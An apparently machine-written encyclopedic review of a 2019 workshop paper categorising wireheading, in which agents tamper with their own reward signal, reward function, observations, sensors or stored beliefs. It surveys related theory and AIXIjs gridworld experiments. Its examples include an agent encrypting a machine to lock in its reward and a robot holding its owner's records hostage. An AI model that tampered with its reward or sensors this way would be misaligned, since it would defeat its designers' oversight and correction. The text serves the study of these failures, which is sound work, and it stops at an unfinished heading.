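# Arushi Majha and the 2019 taxonomy of wireheading in partially embedded agents

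## Wireheading and embedded agents before the paper, 1954 to early 2019

Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami's *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019) is a short workshop paper about wireheading, the usual word for how an artificial agent that learns from rewards might tamper with its own workings to collect the reward without doing the job. The paper sorts the ways this can happen, demonstrates some of them in a small simulated world, and proposes a formal definition of the agents prone to it. Majha was at the University of Cambridge, Sarkar at the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Pune, and Zagami at RAISE, a group building an online course on AI safety. According to a note on the paper, all three contributed equally.

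### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring it. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the rest of the world, called the environment, returns an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the actions, observations and rewards so far. Learning means finding a policy that earns a lot of reward over time.

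The designer's actual goal is not part of this loop. The designer chooses a rule for giving rewards and hopes that a high total reward will correspond to good work. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realize that it can alter its sensors to report 1 whatever happens on the board.

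Majha and her co-authors start from AIXI, a model of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, set out in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Three equations define it. Stripped of some indices, the first is

$$\xi(o_{1:t}\,r_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,o_{1:t}r_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. $U$ is the machine that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. AIXI weights a sequence of observations and rewards by adding up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every program that would have produced it. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations of the world start with a large advantage. Programs that contradict what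 the agent has already seen drop out of the sum.

The second equation scores a policy $\pi$ by the reward it can expect, given those weights and the history so far:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one that arrives now. The third equation says that AIXI follows whichever policy scores highest:

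$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}$$

Nobody can run AIXI, because its formula sums over all programs and no procedure can determine in general what each one will output. Researchers use simplified approximations instead, and the 2019 experiments used AIXIjs, a software platform for such approximations.

For wireheading, the most important feature of the equations is that actions cannot change the weights, the discounting or the maximisation. These are all outside $q$, which takes actions as input and outputs only observations and rewards.

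### From rats to delusion boxes

The idea of wireheading goes back to an accidental discovery in an experiment on a rat. James Olds had placed an electrode in the rat's brain, put it in an open field, and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock. Tests followed in a Skinner chamber, a box in which the animal's own behaviour can trigger the reward. Olds and Milner published the finding in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction novella. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) traces the name to the rats and puts pleasure-giving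 drugs and people with brain electrodes in the same family.

The analogy is loose in one respect. Experimenters implanted the rat's electrode, whereas the worry with artificial agents is that a good enough optimiser will find or build the shortcut itself because the shortcut scores well.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned that worry into a formal argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave an agent modeled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent that can rewrite everything the agent receives. Each action consists of an ordinary move in the world and a small program for the box to run on the incoming observation. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged.

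Will a reinforcement learner use it? Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to its world containing such a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it can expect more than $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even granting it full reward in every world that has no box. The first figure overtakes the second once

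$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects to get 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. This threshold rises with the amount the agent expects from honest work, but stays below certainty as long as that amount is less than the maximum.

Ring and Orseau asked the same question about three other agents. One pursues a goal defined over its observations, and it programs the box to show the goal achieved. Another scores points for predicting its inputs, and it makes those inputs trivially predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and some of them are sketches. The reinforcement-learning result is the firmest of the four and also the most awkward, because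 that agent can fake its reward and remain fully competent, since it still sees everything else accurately.

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper distinguishes the reward a truthful judge would give for the state of the world from the reward the agent receives, which the ordinary reinforcement learning loop treats as the same. A "self-delusion function" turns the first into the second. It leaves the reward unchanged if the sensor is honest, and returns 1 whatever the true reward if the sensor is jammed. A reinforcement learner maximises the reward it receives, so it has an incentive to jam the sensor. A "utility agent", which Bill Hibbard had proposed earlier, has no such incentive because it scores the state of the world directly and doesn't use the received reward. But someone has to write its utility function in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world, which may be unreadable in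 a neural network.

Everitt and Hutter designed an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They show that this change alone leaves the agent's calculations identical to those of an ordinary reinforcement learner, so they add a constraint. The agent forecasts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the true utility function would give, and it may take only actions for which the two forecasts agree. Suppose a chess agent has no idea which positions win, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. If it jams its sensor at 1, the first forecast gives reward 1 a probability of one, and the second gives it a probability of one third. The mismatch rules the action out, so the designer doesn't have to forbid sensor-jamming explicitly. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves open how to build the two forecasts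 so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

### Agents inside their environment

Ring and Orseau had complained that standard theory places agents "outside" the environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, made that complaint the centre of a research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call the standard picture dualistic and explain it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

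Demski and Garrabrant reject dualism because every real machine is, like their character Emmy, part of the environment it acts on. Theory built for Alexei, who stands outside his environment, breaks when applied to her. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it has to be more powerful than any environment it considers. Even choosing between two actions becomes unclear for an embedded agent, because an agent that knows its own program may know which action it will take, and the usual calculation of the other action's expected value then divides zero by zero.

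They treat wireheading as one problem among many. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want, so it will use its intelligence to take control. On this account a dualistic agent can wirehead, because the button is part of the environment, which the agent's actions can affect. Majha and colleagues instead define a dualistic agent as one whose actions affect only the state of the outside world and cannot directly change its reward, observations or beliefs, and they hold that such an agent does not wirehead. The two papers mostly disagree about whether the button counts as part of the world or part of the agent, but that choice determines what counts as wireheading.

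*Embedded Agency* surveys obstacles but offers no finished theory of embedded agents like Emmy. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami write that such a theory "has so far proven elusive", and they instead study partially embedded agents, which fall between AIXI and fully embedded agents like Emmy. These agents resemble AIXI in most respects, except that their actions can affect some of their own parts.

### Causal diagrams and the 2018 report

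The paper uses graphs to show which parts the agent can reach. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal rules for this kind of graph, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a gentler account. Each node stands for something that can vary. A square is a decision, a diamond is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and a circle is anything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

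Take a vacuum-cleaning robot, with a square $A$ for what the robot does, a circle $S$ for the state of the floor, and a diamond $R$ for the reward:

$$A \rightarrow S \rightarrow R$$

The robot's action $A$ can change the floor, and the state of the floor determines the reward $R$. There is no arrow directly from $A$ to $R$, so the robot can raise its reward only by changing the floor. Adding that arrow represents a robot that has found a way to write to the memory that stores its reward. It can then get a high reward without cleaning the floor.

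In the formal paper, an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to a diamond. The chain shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers behind the arrows. If writing to the memory crashed the robot and lost the reward, the arrow would still be there, but the robot would have no reason to write to the memory.

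In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter applied graphs of this sort, without the special shapes, to whole reinforcement-learning systems. A green arrow marks the influence the designer intends, from the agent's action to the state of the world, and red arrows mark unintended influences. They go through the graph node by node. For each function, such as the rule that computes rewards, they ask whether the designer could have got it wrong and whether the agent could change it. For each signal, they ask whether it could mislead and whether the agent could overwrite it. These questions distinguish an agent that exploits a bad reward rule as it stands from one that corrupts a rule or signal, two failures that people often treat as the same.

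The report describes three set-ups. In the first, a person writes the reward function before launch and nobody updates it afterwards. An automated system administrator finds the variable in memory that tracks its reward, raises it, and encrypts the machine so that nothing can lower the value again. In the second, a human gives out rewards directly, for example by remote control. A household robot that can't hack the remote holds its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is too low. In the third, a separate component keeps learning a reward function from human feedback. A city government run this way finds that it can submit the feedback itself and soon approves everything it does.

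Everitt and Hutter favour the third set-up, where a human can still correct mistakes. Majha and colleagues used the first. This simplifies the problem, since all tampering happens through the machine and there is no person for the agent to threaten or fool, but it also leaves nobody in the model to notice when something goes wrong. The 2018 graph for this set-up has red arrows to the reward signal, the reward function and the observation. The 2019 taxonomy extends these to six kinds of tampering, partly by including the agent's beliefs.

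The report also describes a partial remedy, in which an agent imagines possible futures and grades them with its current reward function instead of adding up the reward signals it expects to receive. Rewriting the function then does not raise a future's grade. Demski and Garrabrant recommend much the same approach, which they credit to Daniel Dewey. In the first set-up, though, the current function still grades observations, so an agent can raise the grade by faking what it sees. Everitt and Hutter class that weakness, along with reward functions that were wrong from the start, as hard to fix while the reward function stays preprogrammed.

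### From the camp in Avila to the workshop in Macao

The three authors did most of the work at the third AI Safety Camp, in Avila, Spain, where they made up the team on embedded agents. Tom Everitt, whose graphs they built on, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave feedback on the topic proposal. In the acknowledgements, the authors also thank Tomas Gavenciak for discussions throughout the project and Mikhail Yagudin for comments.

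Sarkar posted the preprint on 21 June 2019. The paper had a place at the AI safety workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Macao on 11 and 12 August. Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019) edited the workshop's proceedings, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, which came out on 30 July. The DBLP bibliography lists the paper as one of seven posters in *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019).

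## The six kinds of tampering in the 2019 paper

Majha and colleagues build their taxonomy from four diagrams of the same agent. As in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a green arrow marks the intended influence on the world, and red arrows run from the action to the agent's own parts. The red arrows are numbered 1 to 6, and are solid where the agent has a reason to tamper and dashed where tampering would gain it nothing. Whether a kind of tampering benefits the agent depends mostly on what the reward function takes as its input, which changes across the diagrams from the state of the world to the agent's observation and then to its belief.

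The taxonomy does not cover accidents. Everitt and Hutter include a self-improving system that damages its own reward function by mistake, but the 2019 paper mainly concerns tampering that is rational given the agent's design.

### Reward that depends on the state of the world

The first diagram puts only the agent's inputs, the observation $o_t$ and the reward signal $r_t$, where its actions can reach them. Its equations are

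$$s_t \sim \mu(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad (o_t, r_t) \sim \mu(o_t, r_t \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $\mu$ gives the true probabilities of what happens in it, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Arrow 1 runs from the action to the reward signal. The agent benefits from this kind of tampering because it maximises the reward signal. The paper's example is a cleaning agent that finds the memory address holding its reward and writes the highest possible value there.

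Arrow 3, dashed in this diagram, runs from the action to the observation. No path leads from the observation to the reward of the same step, so a robot that faked its camera picture would earn the same reward as before.

Observations can still affect later rewards indirectly, because the agent chooses its next action partly on the basis of what it has observed. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The robot might therefore wipe its lens, but it has no reason to fake the picture. Majha and colleagues are right about faking, but their statement that the agent "doesn't care about influencing observations" is a bit too strong.

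The second diagram adds a human designer, who has some utility function in mind and tries to write it into an initial reward function $R_0$. The designer also specifies an initial observation function $O_0$, which turns states of the world into observations. Both functions then persist from step to step:

$$R_t = f_R(R_{t-1}, s_t, a_t), \qquad O_t = f_O(O_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

If nothing interferes, $R_t$ stays equal to $R_0$. But the action $a_t$ is among the inputs, so the agent may be able to rewrite the function (arrow 2) to give the maximum reward in every state of the world, clean or filthy. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update.

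Arrow 4, from the action to the observation function, is dashed for the same reason as arrow 3. The reward function depends directly on the state, so altering the camera's software cannot raise the reward. The printed equation for the reward signal doesn't quite fit this argument, because it includes past observations among the reward's inputs. Both the text and the diagram require that the reward not depend on observations.

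### Reward that depends on observations

A reward function that reads the state of the world directly is convenient in theory, but no robot has one. A program that scores a cleaning robot can't inspect the floor itself, only what the robot's sensors report about it. The third diagram therefore replaces the state with the observation:

$$r_t = R_t(o_t)$$

Tampering through arrows 3 and 4 can now also increase the agent's reward. Let $o_{\max}$ be the observation that the reward function scores highest, for instance a view of a spotless floor. An agent using arrow 3 overwrites the observation, so that it receives $o_{\max}$ from then on, whatever its camera picks up. An agent using arrow 4 rewrites the observation function so that $O_t(s) = o_{\max}$ for every state $s$.

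The 2018 report had put these two under one heading, corruption of the sensors' hardware or software. Its example was a surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits its cameras. Separating the two gives the taxonomy a regular pattern, in which the agent can attack either a value or the rule that produces it. Everitt and Hutter had drawn that distinction for rewards, noting that a corrupted reward signal affects one time step while a corrupted reward function may have a lasting effect. In the 2019 paper, the two mostly don't differ in duration, because an agent using arrow 3 fakes all its future observations. They still differ in which part of the machine has stopped working, which would matter to an engineer looking for the fault, but the agent collects the same reward either way.

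Majha and colleagues add that a reward function may more generally take in the whole history of actions and observations. This weakens the case for arrows 3 and 4 more than they acknowledge. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent should push a diamond into a goal area, but can instead stick fake pictures of diamonds on its camera. A reward function that takes in the history can give reward only if the agent steps up once, then moves right, then stops. Faking the view then brings no reward, although the reward still depends on the history. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is hardly a practical solution, since anyone able to write such a function could usually program the right moves directly.

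### Hibbard's proposal and the stored belief

A robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt has a reason to close its eyes. As a remedy, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and their wellbeing in his mental model motivates him. A delusion that cut him off from the dogs' actual condition would not serve that motive.

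He works through two small environments in which the agent could fake its observations. In the second, the agent observes a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. With accurate observations, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it does not fake them.

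Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples rather than a general proof. He also notes that the effect depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world that the agent had fully learned, it would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason to keep its observations accurate.

The fourth diagram in the 2019 paper gives the agent a reward function of roughly this kind:

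$$b_t = B_t(s_t \mid \text{history}), \qquad r_t = R_t(b_t)$$

The belief $b_t$ is a set of probabilities over possible states of the world. The belief update function $B_t$ computes $b_t$ from past actions and observations, usually by approximating Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The robot should no longer benefit from closing its eyes, because a sensible update rule does not treat closed eyes as evidence that the room is clean.

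Majha and colleagues reply that the belief is itself a part of the machine. Suppose the cleaning agent updates its beliefs perfectly and earns more reward the more order it believes there is. If that belief sits in memory, and the agent can inspect and edit its memory, it may simply write in the most rewarding belief,

$$b_{\max} = \arg\max_b R_t(b)$$

This is arrow 5. For arrow 6, the agent replaces the subroutine $B_t$ with one that returns $b_{\max}$ regardless of the evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent either change, since it only specifies how a belief should respond to evidence and can't stop a program from writing to the place where the belief is stored.

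The table lists all six arrows. The robot examples for arrows 1, 5 and 6 follow the paper, and the other three are illustrations.

| Arrow | Part attacked | What the agent does to it | Cleaning-robot example | First diagram where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward signal $r_t$ | Overwrites the number | Writes the top score into the memory address that holds its reward | First |
| 2 | Reward function $R_t$ | Makes every input give maximum reward | Edits the scoring program so that a filthy floor earns full marks | Second |
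| 3 | Observation $o_t$ | Replaces what the sensors deliver | Feeds in a stored picture of a spotless floor | Third |
| 4 | Observation function $O_t$ | Makes every state produce the best observation | Rewrites the camera software so that every room looks spotless | Third |
| 5 | Belief $b_t$ | Overwrites the stored probabilities | Writes "the room is in order" into memory | Fourth |
| 6 | Belief update function $B_t$ | Makes all evidence lead to the best belief | Swaps its updating subroutine for one that always concludes the room is in order | Fourth |

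### A robot with a covered lens

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. A robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the room being clean. Its camera never reports dirt in a clean room but misses the dirt in a dirty room one time in ten.

Suppose first that the robot earns 1 for seeing no dirt and 0 for seeing some. If it leaves the lens uncovered, it will see no dirt with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, so its expected reward is 0.37. If it covers the lens, it is certain to see no dirt and earn 1.

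Now let the reward be the probability that the robot gives to "clean". With the lens covered, it will see no dirt whether the room is clean or not, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{no dirt seen, lens covered}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

The robot's probability is back where it started, but only because its update rule accounts for the robot having covered the lens. A rule that ignored the robot's own actions would treat the blank view as an ordinary look at a room with no visible dirt, and would raise the probability to $0.3/0.37$, or about 0.81. Hibbard insists for a similar reason that utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

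An open lens doesn't raise the expected reward by itself either. Looking raises the belief to 0.81 with probability 0.37 and lowers it to zero with probability 0.63, so the average is still 0.3. The open lens has an advantage because the robot needs to see the dirt to remove it, and removing it is an honest way to raise the belief.

Overwriting the stored belief immediately gives a reward of 1. Majha and colleagues therefore argue that when reward depends on beliefs instead of observations, the agent no longer gains from covering the lens but still gains from editing its memory.

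Their reply depends on a particular reading of Hibbard's proposal. In the equation $r_t = R_t(b_t)$, the reward at each later step comes from whatever belief the memory then holds, so the agent can gain reward by doctoring that belief. The agents in Hibbard's examples instead compare plans using the model they have already learned. Under that model, a plan to doctor the robot's memory scores badly because it leaves the room as dirty as before. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard uses the same reasoning to explain why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his family, and he cares about both now.

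Hibbard had also proved that an agent of this general type will not choose to rewrite its own utility function, but his proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, which is not true for embedded agents. He acknowledges in the same paper that an agent may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting its machinery.

A belief-based reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident in one of two states. One version of its model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a fixed reward function would encourage opposite behaviour although nothing in the world had changed. Ordinary training can cause this problem without any tampering.

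### From an arrow to an incentive

The fourth diagram still has a path from the robot's action through its observation and belief to its reward. The robot uses that path when it covers the lens, but it gains nothing. A path therefore can't be enough to give the agent a reason to tamper.

In the formal theory of these diagrams, too, a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) includes a theorem that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) count a diagram as admitting an incentive if at least one model with that structure has it. These results cover one decision, while the 2019 diagrams describe a repeating loop, although in many settings the choice of a whole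 policy can count as the single decision.

For reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can show that an agent has no instrumental goal of a certain kind, meaning no reason to pursue something as a means to reward, but can never show that the agent has one. Their example, which applies to arrow 2, is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. The agent gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the diagram contains the path.

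By this standard, the dashed arrows in the 2019 diagrams are better supported than the solid ones. The dashed arrows mark missing links, and a missing link rules out a gain by that route. The solid arrows need more support. For the third diagram, Majha and colleagues infer directly from a link between observations and rewards that the agent has an incentive to manipulate its observations. For the fourth, they write only that the agent "may have an incentive", which would have been the right wording for both.

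The stronger wording can be defended with an assumption that the arrows do not show. In the paper's descriptions of tampering, the agent can permanently set the part it attacks to any value it likes, and no drawback is mentioned. Under the reward function $R_t(o_t)$, an agent that can fix its observation at $o_{\max}$ forever gets the highest reward available at every later step. A policy that doesn't tamper can match this only by earning the maximum at every step too. So the agent has an incentive to tamper in almost any task worth setting, but that incentive comes from how powerful and easy the tampering is. If the robot needed a week to break into its own memory but could clean the room in an hour, the same diagram would apply, but the incentive might disappear.

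Majha and colleagues state one limitation, which they take from the 2018 report. Their approach assumes objective action and observation channels, meaning that there is a fact about where the agent's inputs and outputs begin and end, and that the agent and its designer agree on it. They do not address the errors that could arise if the agent used a different definition.

A robot that covers its camera lens with a cloth can be classified in two ways. The paper defines the state as everything in the world that the other parts of the diagram do not capture, and loosely treats observations as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors. The cloth is an object in the room, and the camera records it accurately, so on one reading the robot has only changed the state, which is the green arrow and counts as legitimate. On another reading, it has tampered with its observation. Everitt and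 colleagues address this by asking whether the agent has pushed the relation between its observations and the task-relevant features outside the range the designer intended. By that test, turning the camera elsewhere can be acceptable while taping a picture over it is not, but the answer depends on the designer's intentions as well as on the arrows.

Everitt and Hutter also consider a more capable agent that builds a second set of sensors and controls. It uses these to pursue its own plans while showing the original sensors, which still feed its reward function, a scene that yields high reward. Everitt and Hutter argue that their idealised agents would not look for such plans, because those agents optimise only over policies that use the original sensors and controls. They leave open how to guarantee the same for a real machine.

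## The gridworld experiments and the formal definitions

Majha and colleagues tested the first four arrows in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs small AIXI-like agents in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University co-supervised by Hutter, presented the software. The software already included a demonstration of wireheading.

### AIXIjs and its wireheading demo

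The agent, a robot called Roger, starts in the top left corner of a square grid. At each step it moves one tile in any of four directions or stands still. It loses 1 point for moving and 5 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser somewhere in the grid gives 100 points with a fixed probability, usually 0.75, at each step the robot spends on it. The robot observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so a dispenser looks like empty floor until it gives out points.

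In the standard version, the robot knows the layout of the maze and that there is one dispenser, but not where it is. It starts by giving every free tile the same probability of holding the dispenser, then lowers that probability for tiles it has tried without success. AIXI's sum over all programs thus reduces to a sum over possible grids, one for each place the dispenser could be.

A planner based on Monte Carlo tree search replaces AIXI's maximisation over all policies. Before each move, it simulates several hundred possible futures, focusing on the promising ones, and picks the move with the best estimated outcome. Each simulated future ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Aslanides mostly used a horizon of 6 and 600 simulated futures per move.

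The wireheading demo adds a blue tile. Once the robot has stepped on it, every later reward equals the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. In the run that Aslanides shows, the robot searches for the dispenser as usual until it is within six steps of the blue tile, then heads straight for the tile. After that, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, since they all give the same reward.

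The robot could plan a route to the blue tile only if its model of the grid already included what the tile does. A real machine would first have to find out that tampering is possible, and the demo therefore skips this step.

### Four blue tiles

Majha and colleagues used grids from 7×7 to 20×20, with walls, dispensers and the same kind of planner. They used the existing demo to test arrow 1, since its blue tile overwrites the reward signal. They then wrote three variants. For arrow 2, the tile rewrites the reward function so that every state earns the maximum. For arrow 3, it disconnects the observation from the observation function, after which the robot sees dispensers all around it. For arrow 4, it rewrites the observation function so that every location appears to contain a dispenser. They did not test arrows 5 and 6, which concern beliefs.

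The robot tampered in all four variants. It sometimes missed the opportunity because its computing power was limited, but Majha and colleagues report that it tampered consistently once they set a high enough horizon. They don't give the number of runs, the rate of tampering or the horizon values. Their evidence is a screenshot of each variant and a comparison of two runs, one with an opportunity to tamper and one without.

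Such figures would have been easy to collect, because Aslanides's code page for the software, *AIXIjs*, includes a command for repeating an experiment many times. The web page *Roger the robot :)* lists the commands behind another AIXIjs paper, *Strong Asymptotic Optimality in General Environments*. Those commands specify 50 runs of 200 steps, grids of width 10 and 20, and a horizon of 6.

More runs would not have separated the four arrows, because the planner faces the same future in every variant. The robot walks to the blue tile and then collects the maximum reward whatever it does. A more informative test would have used a tile that changes only the robot's observations while its reward still depends on the true state of the grid. According to the diagrams, the robot would have no reason to seek out that tile. Checking whether it ignored the tile, but went to it once the reward depended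 on observations, would have tested the taxonomy's main idea. The paper reports no such comparison.

In the original AIXIjs grid, observations show only walls, and the reward arrives alongside the observation instead of being calculated from it. The variants for arrows 3 and 4, in which the robot "sees" dispensers everywhere, need richer observations and a reward that depends on them. The paper's equations describe such a reward, but its account of the experiments doesn't explain how the code produced one. If the tile changed the reward along with the observation, these two variants would repeat the test of arrow 1.

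Majha and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only the AIXIjs demo had previously verified theoretical predictions about wireheading by experiment. This overlooks *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which also used AIXIjs and also had a tempting blue tile. That tile showed a reward of 1 although its true reward was 0, while uncorrupted goal tiles gave 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. Each agent was run 100 times for a million steps. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions by trial and error, spent almost all their time stuck on the blue tile.

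In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a garden in which the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, all the plants look watered. They trained two kinds of deep reinforcement learner for a million steps, from 20 random starting points each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both kinds learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019) had approached wireheading as a kind of addiction and studied it in Q-learning agents playing Snake.

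The two gridworld experiments from 2017 are stronger evidence than the 2019 ones in one respect, because the 2017 agents had to discover the shortcut by experience. The attempt to build a separate tile for each part of the agent that could be tampered with was new in 2019.

### What the horizon measures

Suppose that honest work pays 0.6 a step, and that the blue tile is four unpaid steps away and then pays 1 a step. Over a horizon of $m$ steps, without discounting, honest work earns $0.6m$ and tampering earns $m - 4$. Tampering is better only if

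$$m - 4 > 0.6m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m > 10$$

With a horizon of 8, the robot keeps working, because work would yield a total reward of 4.8 and tampering would yield 4. It goes to the tile when the horizon is 12, since tampering would then yield 8 and work 7.2.

In the original demo, the rewards are so lopsided that this comparison hardly matters. A robot with a horizon of 5 that is four steps from the tile expects one reward of about $10^{16}$ if it tampers, and at most 500 in total if it is already standing on a dispenser and stays there. Any planner whose horizon reaches the tile will therefore tamper, so the consistent tampering at longer horizons mostly reflects how far ahead the robot plans. The margin may have been smaller in the variants for arrows 3 and 4, where the best observation is a dispenser, but the paper gives no reward values for them.

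A longer horizon isn't always enough for the planner to find the blue tile. With five actions, there are 625 possible sequences of four moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon alone made little difference to performance, since accurate planning over a long horizon needs exponentially more simulated futures. The huge reward in the demo also helps, because a single simulated future that reaches the tile can outweigh all the others.

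The 2017 experiment with the blue tile was a much closer contest. Its discount factor was 0.9, so an agent that stays on a goal tile can expect a total of $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. If it leaves for a blue tile $d$ moves away, crossing empty tiles, it can expect

$$1 + 9 \times 0.9^{\,d-1}$$

This comes to 9.1 for a tile two moves away and about 8.3 for one three moves away. An agent that already has a goal tile should therefore leave it only if the blue tile is at most two moves away. The Q-learning agents ended up on the blue tile anyway, probably because they made one move in ten at random and had no reason to leave once there. Results like this depend on how the agent learns and how much it stands to gain, and an experiment with a reward of $10^{16}$ can't show the effect of either.

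### Whether the gridworld agent is embedded

The blue tile changes what the robot receives without changing the robot itself. In Aslanides's main loop for AIXIjs, the agent and the environment are separate objects. The agent sends the environment an action, receives an observation and a reward, and updates its model. Majha and colleagues describe the original blue tile as replacing the environment's subroutine for producing observations and rewards. In AIXI's equations, that subroutine is part of the environment program $q$, and even a dualistic AIXI can influence what $q$ outputs.

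The gridworld robot is much closer to Alexei, the video-game player that Demski and Garrabrant describe, than to the embedded Emmy. Its environment is a function that takes actions and returns results, its model is a list of complete grids, and the blue tile never affects its planner or stored beliefs. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* gives reinforcement learning as the prototypical example of an algorithm for non-embedded agents.

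The same simulation can be described without tampering if the state of the world includes a switch that records whether the robot has stepped on the blue tile, and the reward depends on that state. The only arrow from the robot's action then leads to the state, and the blue tile is an ordinary source of very large rewards. Everitt and colleagues model wireheading in much this way, as a set of ordinary states in which the observed reward differs from the true one. Those states count as corrupt because the researchers' model includes a true reward function, which the agent never observes.

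Even a change inside the agent can be modelled as happening outside it. Leike and colleagues illustrate self-modification with a grid containing whisky and gold. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller version of the grid and leaves the exploration rate unchanged. Instead, after the agent drinks the whisky, something outside it replaces its chosen action with a random one 90% of the time.

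The robot's behaviour is no more useful to its designer if the blue tile is described as part of the environment, and a diagram that separates out the reward function can still show an engineer which part to protect. But the experiments don't demonstrate anything that only an embedded agent could do. Tests of arrows 5 and 6 might have come closer to doing so. AIXIjs already had agents that score themselves on their beliefs, including one that seeks to become less uncertain about the grid. A tile that overwrote those beliefs would have required the environment to change the agent directly, which the main loop doesn't normally allow.

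### The five definitions

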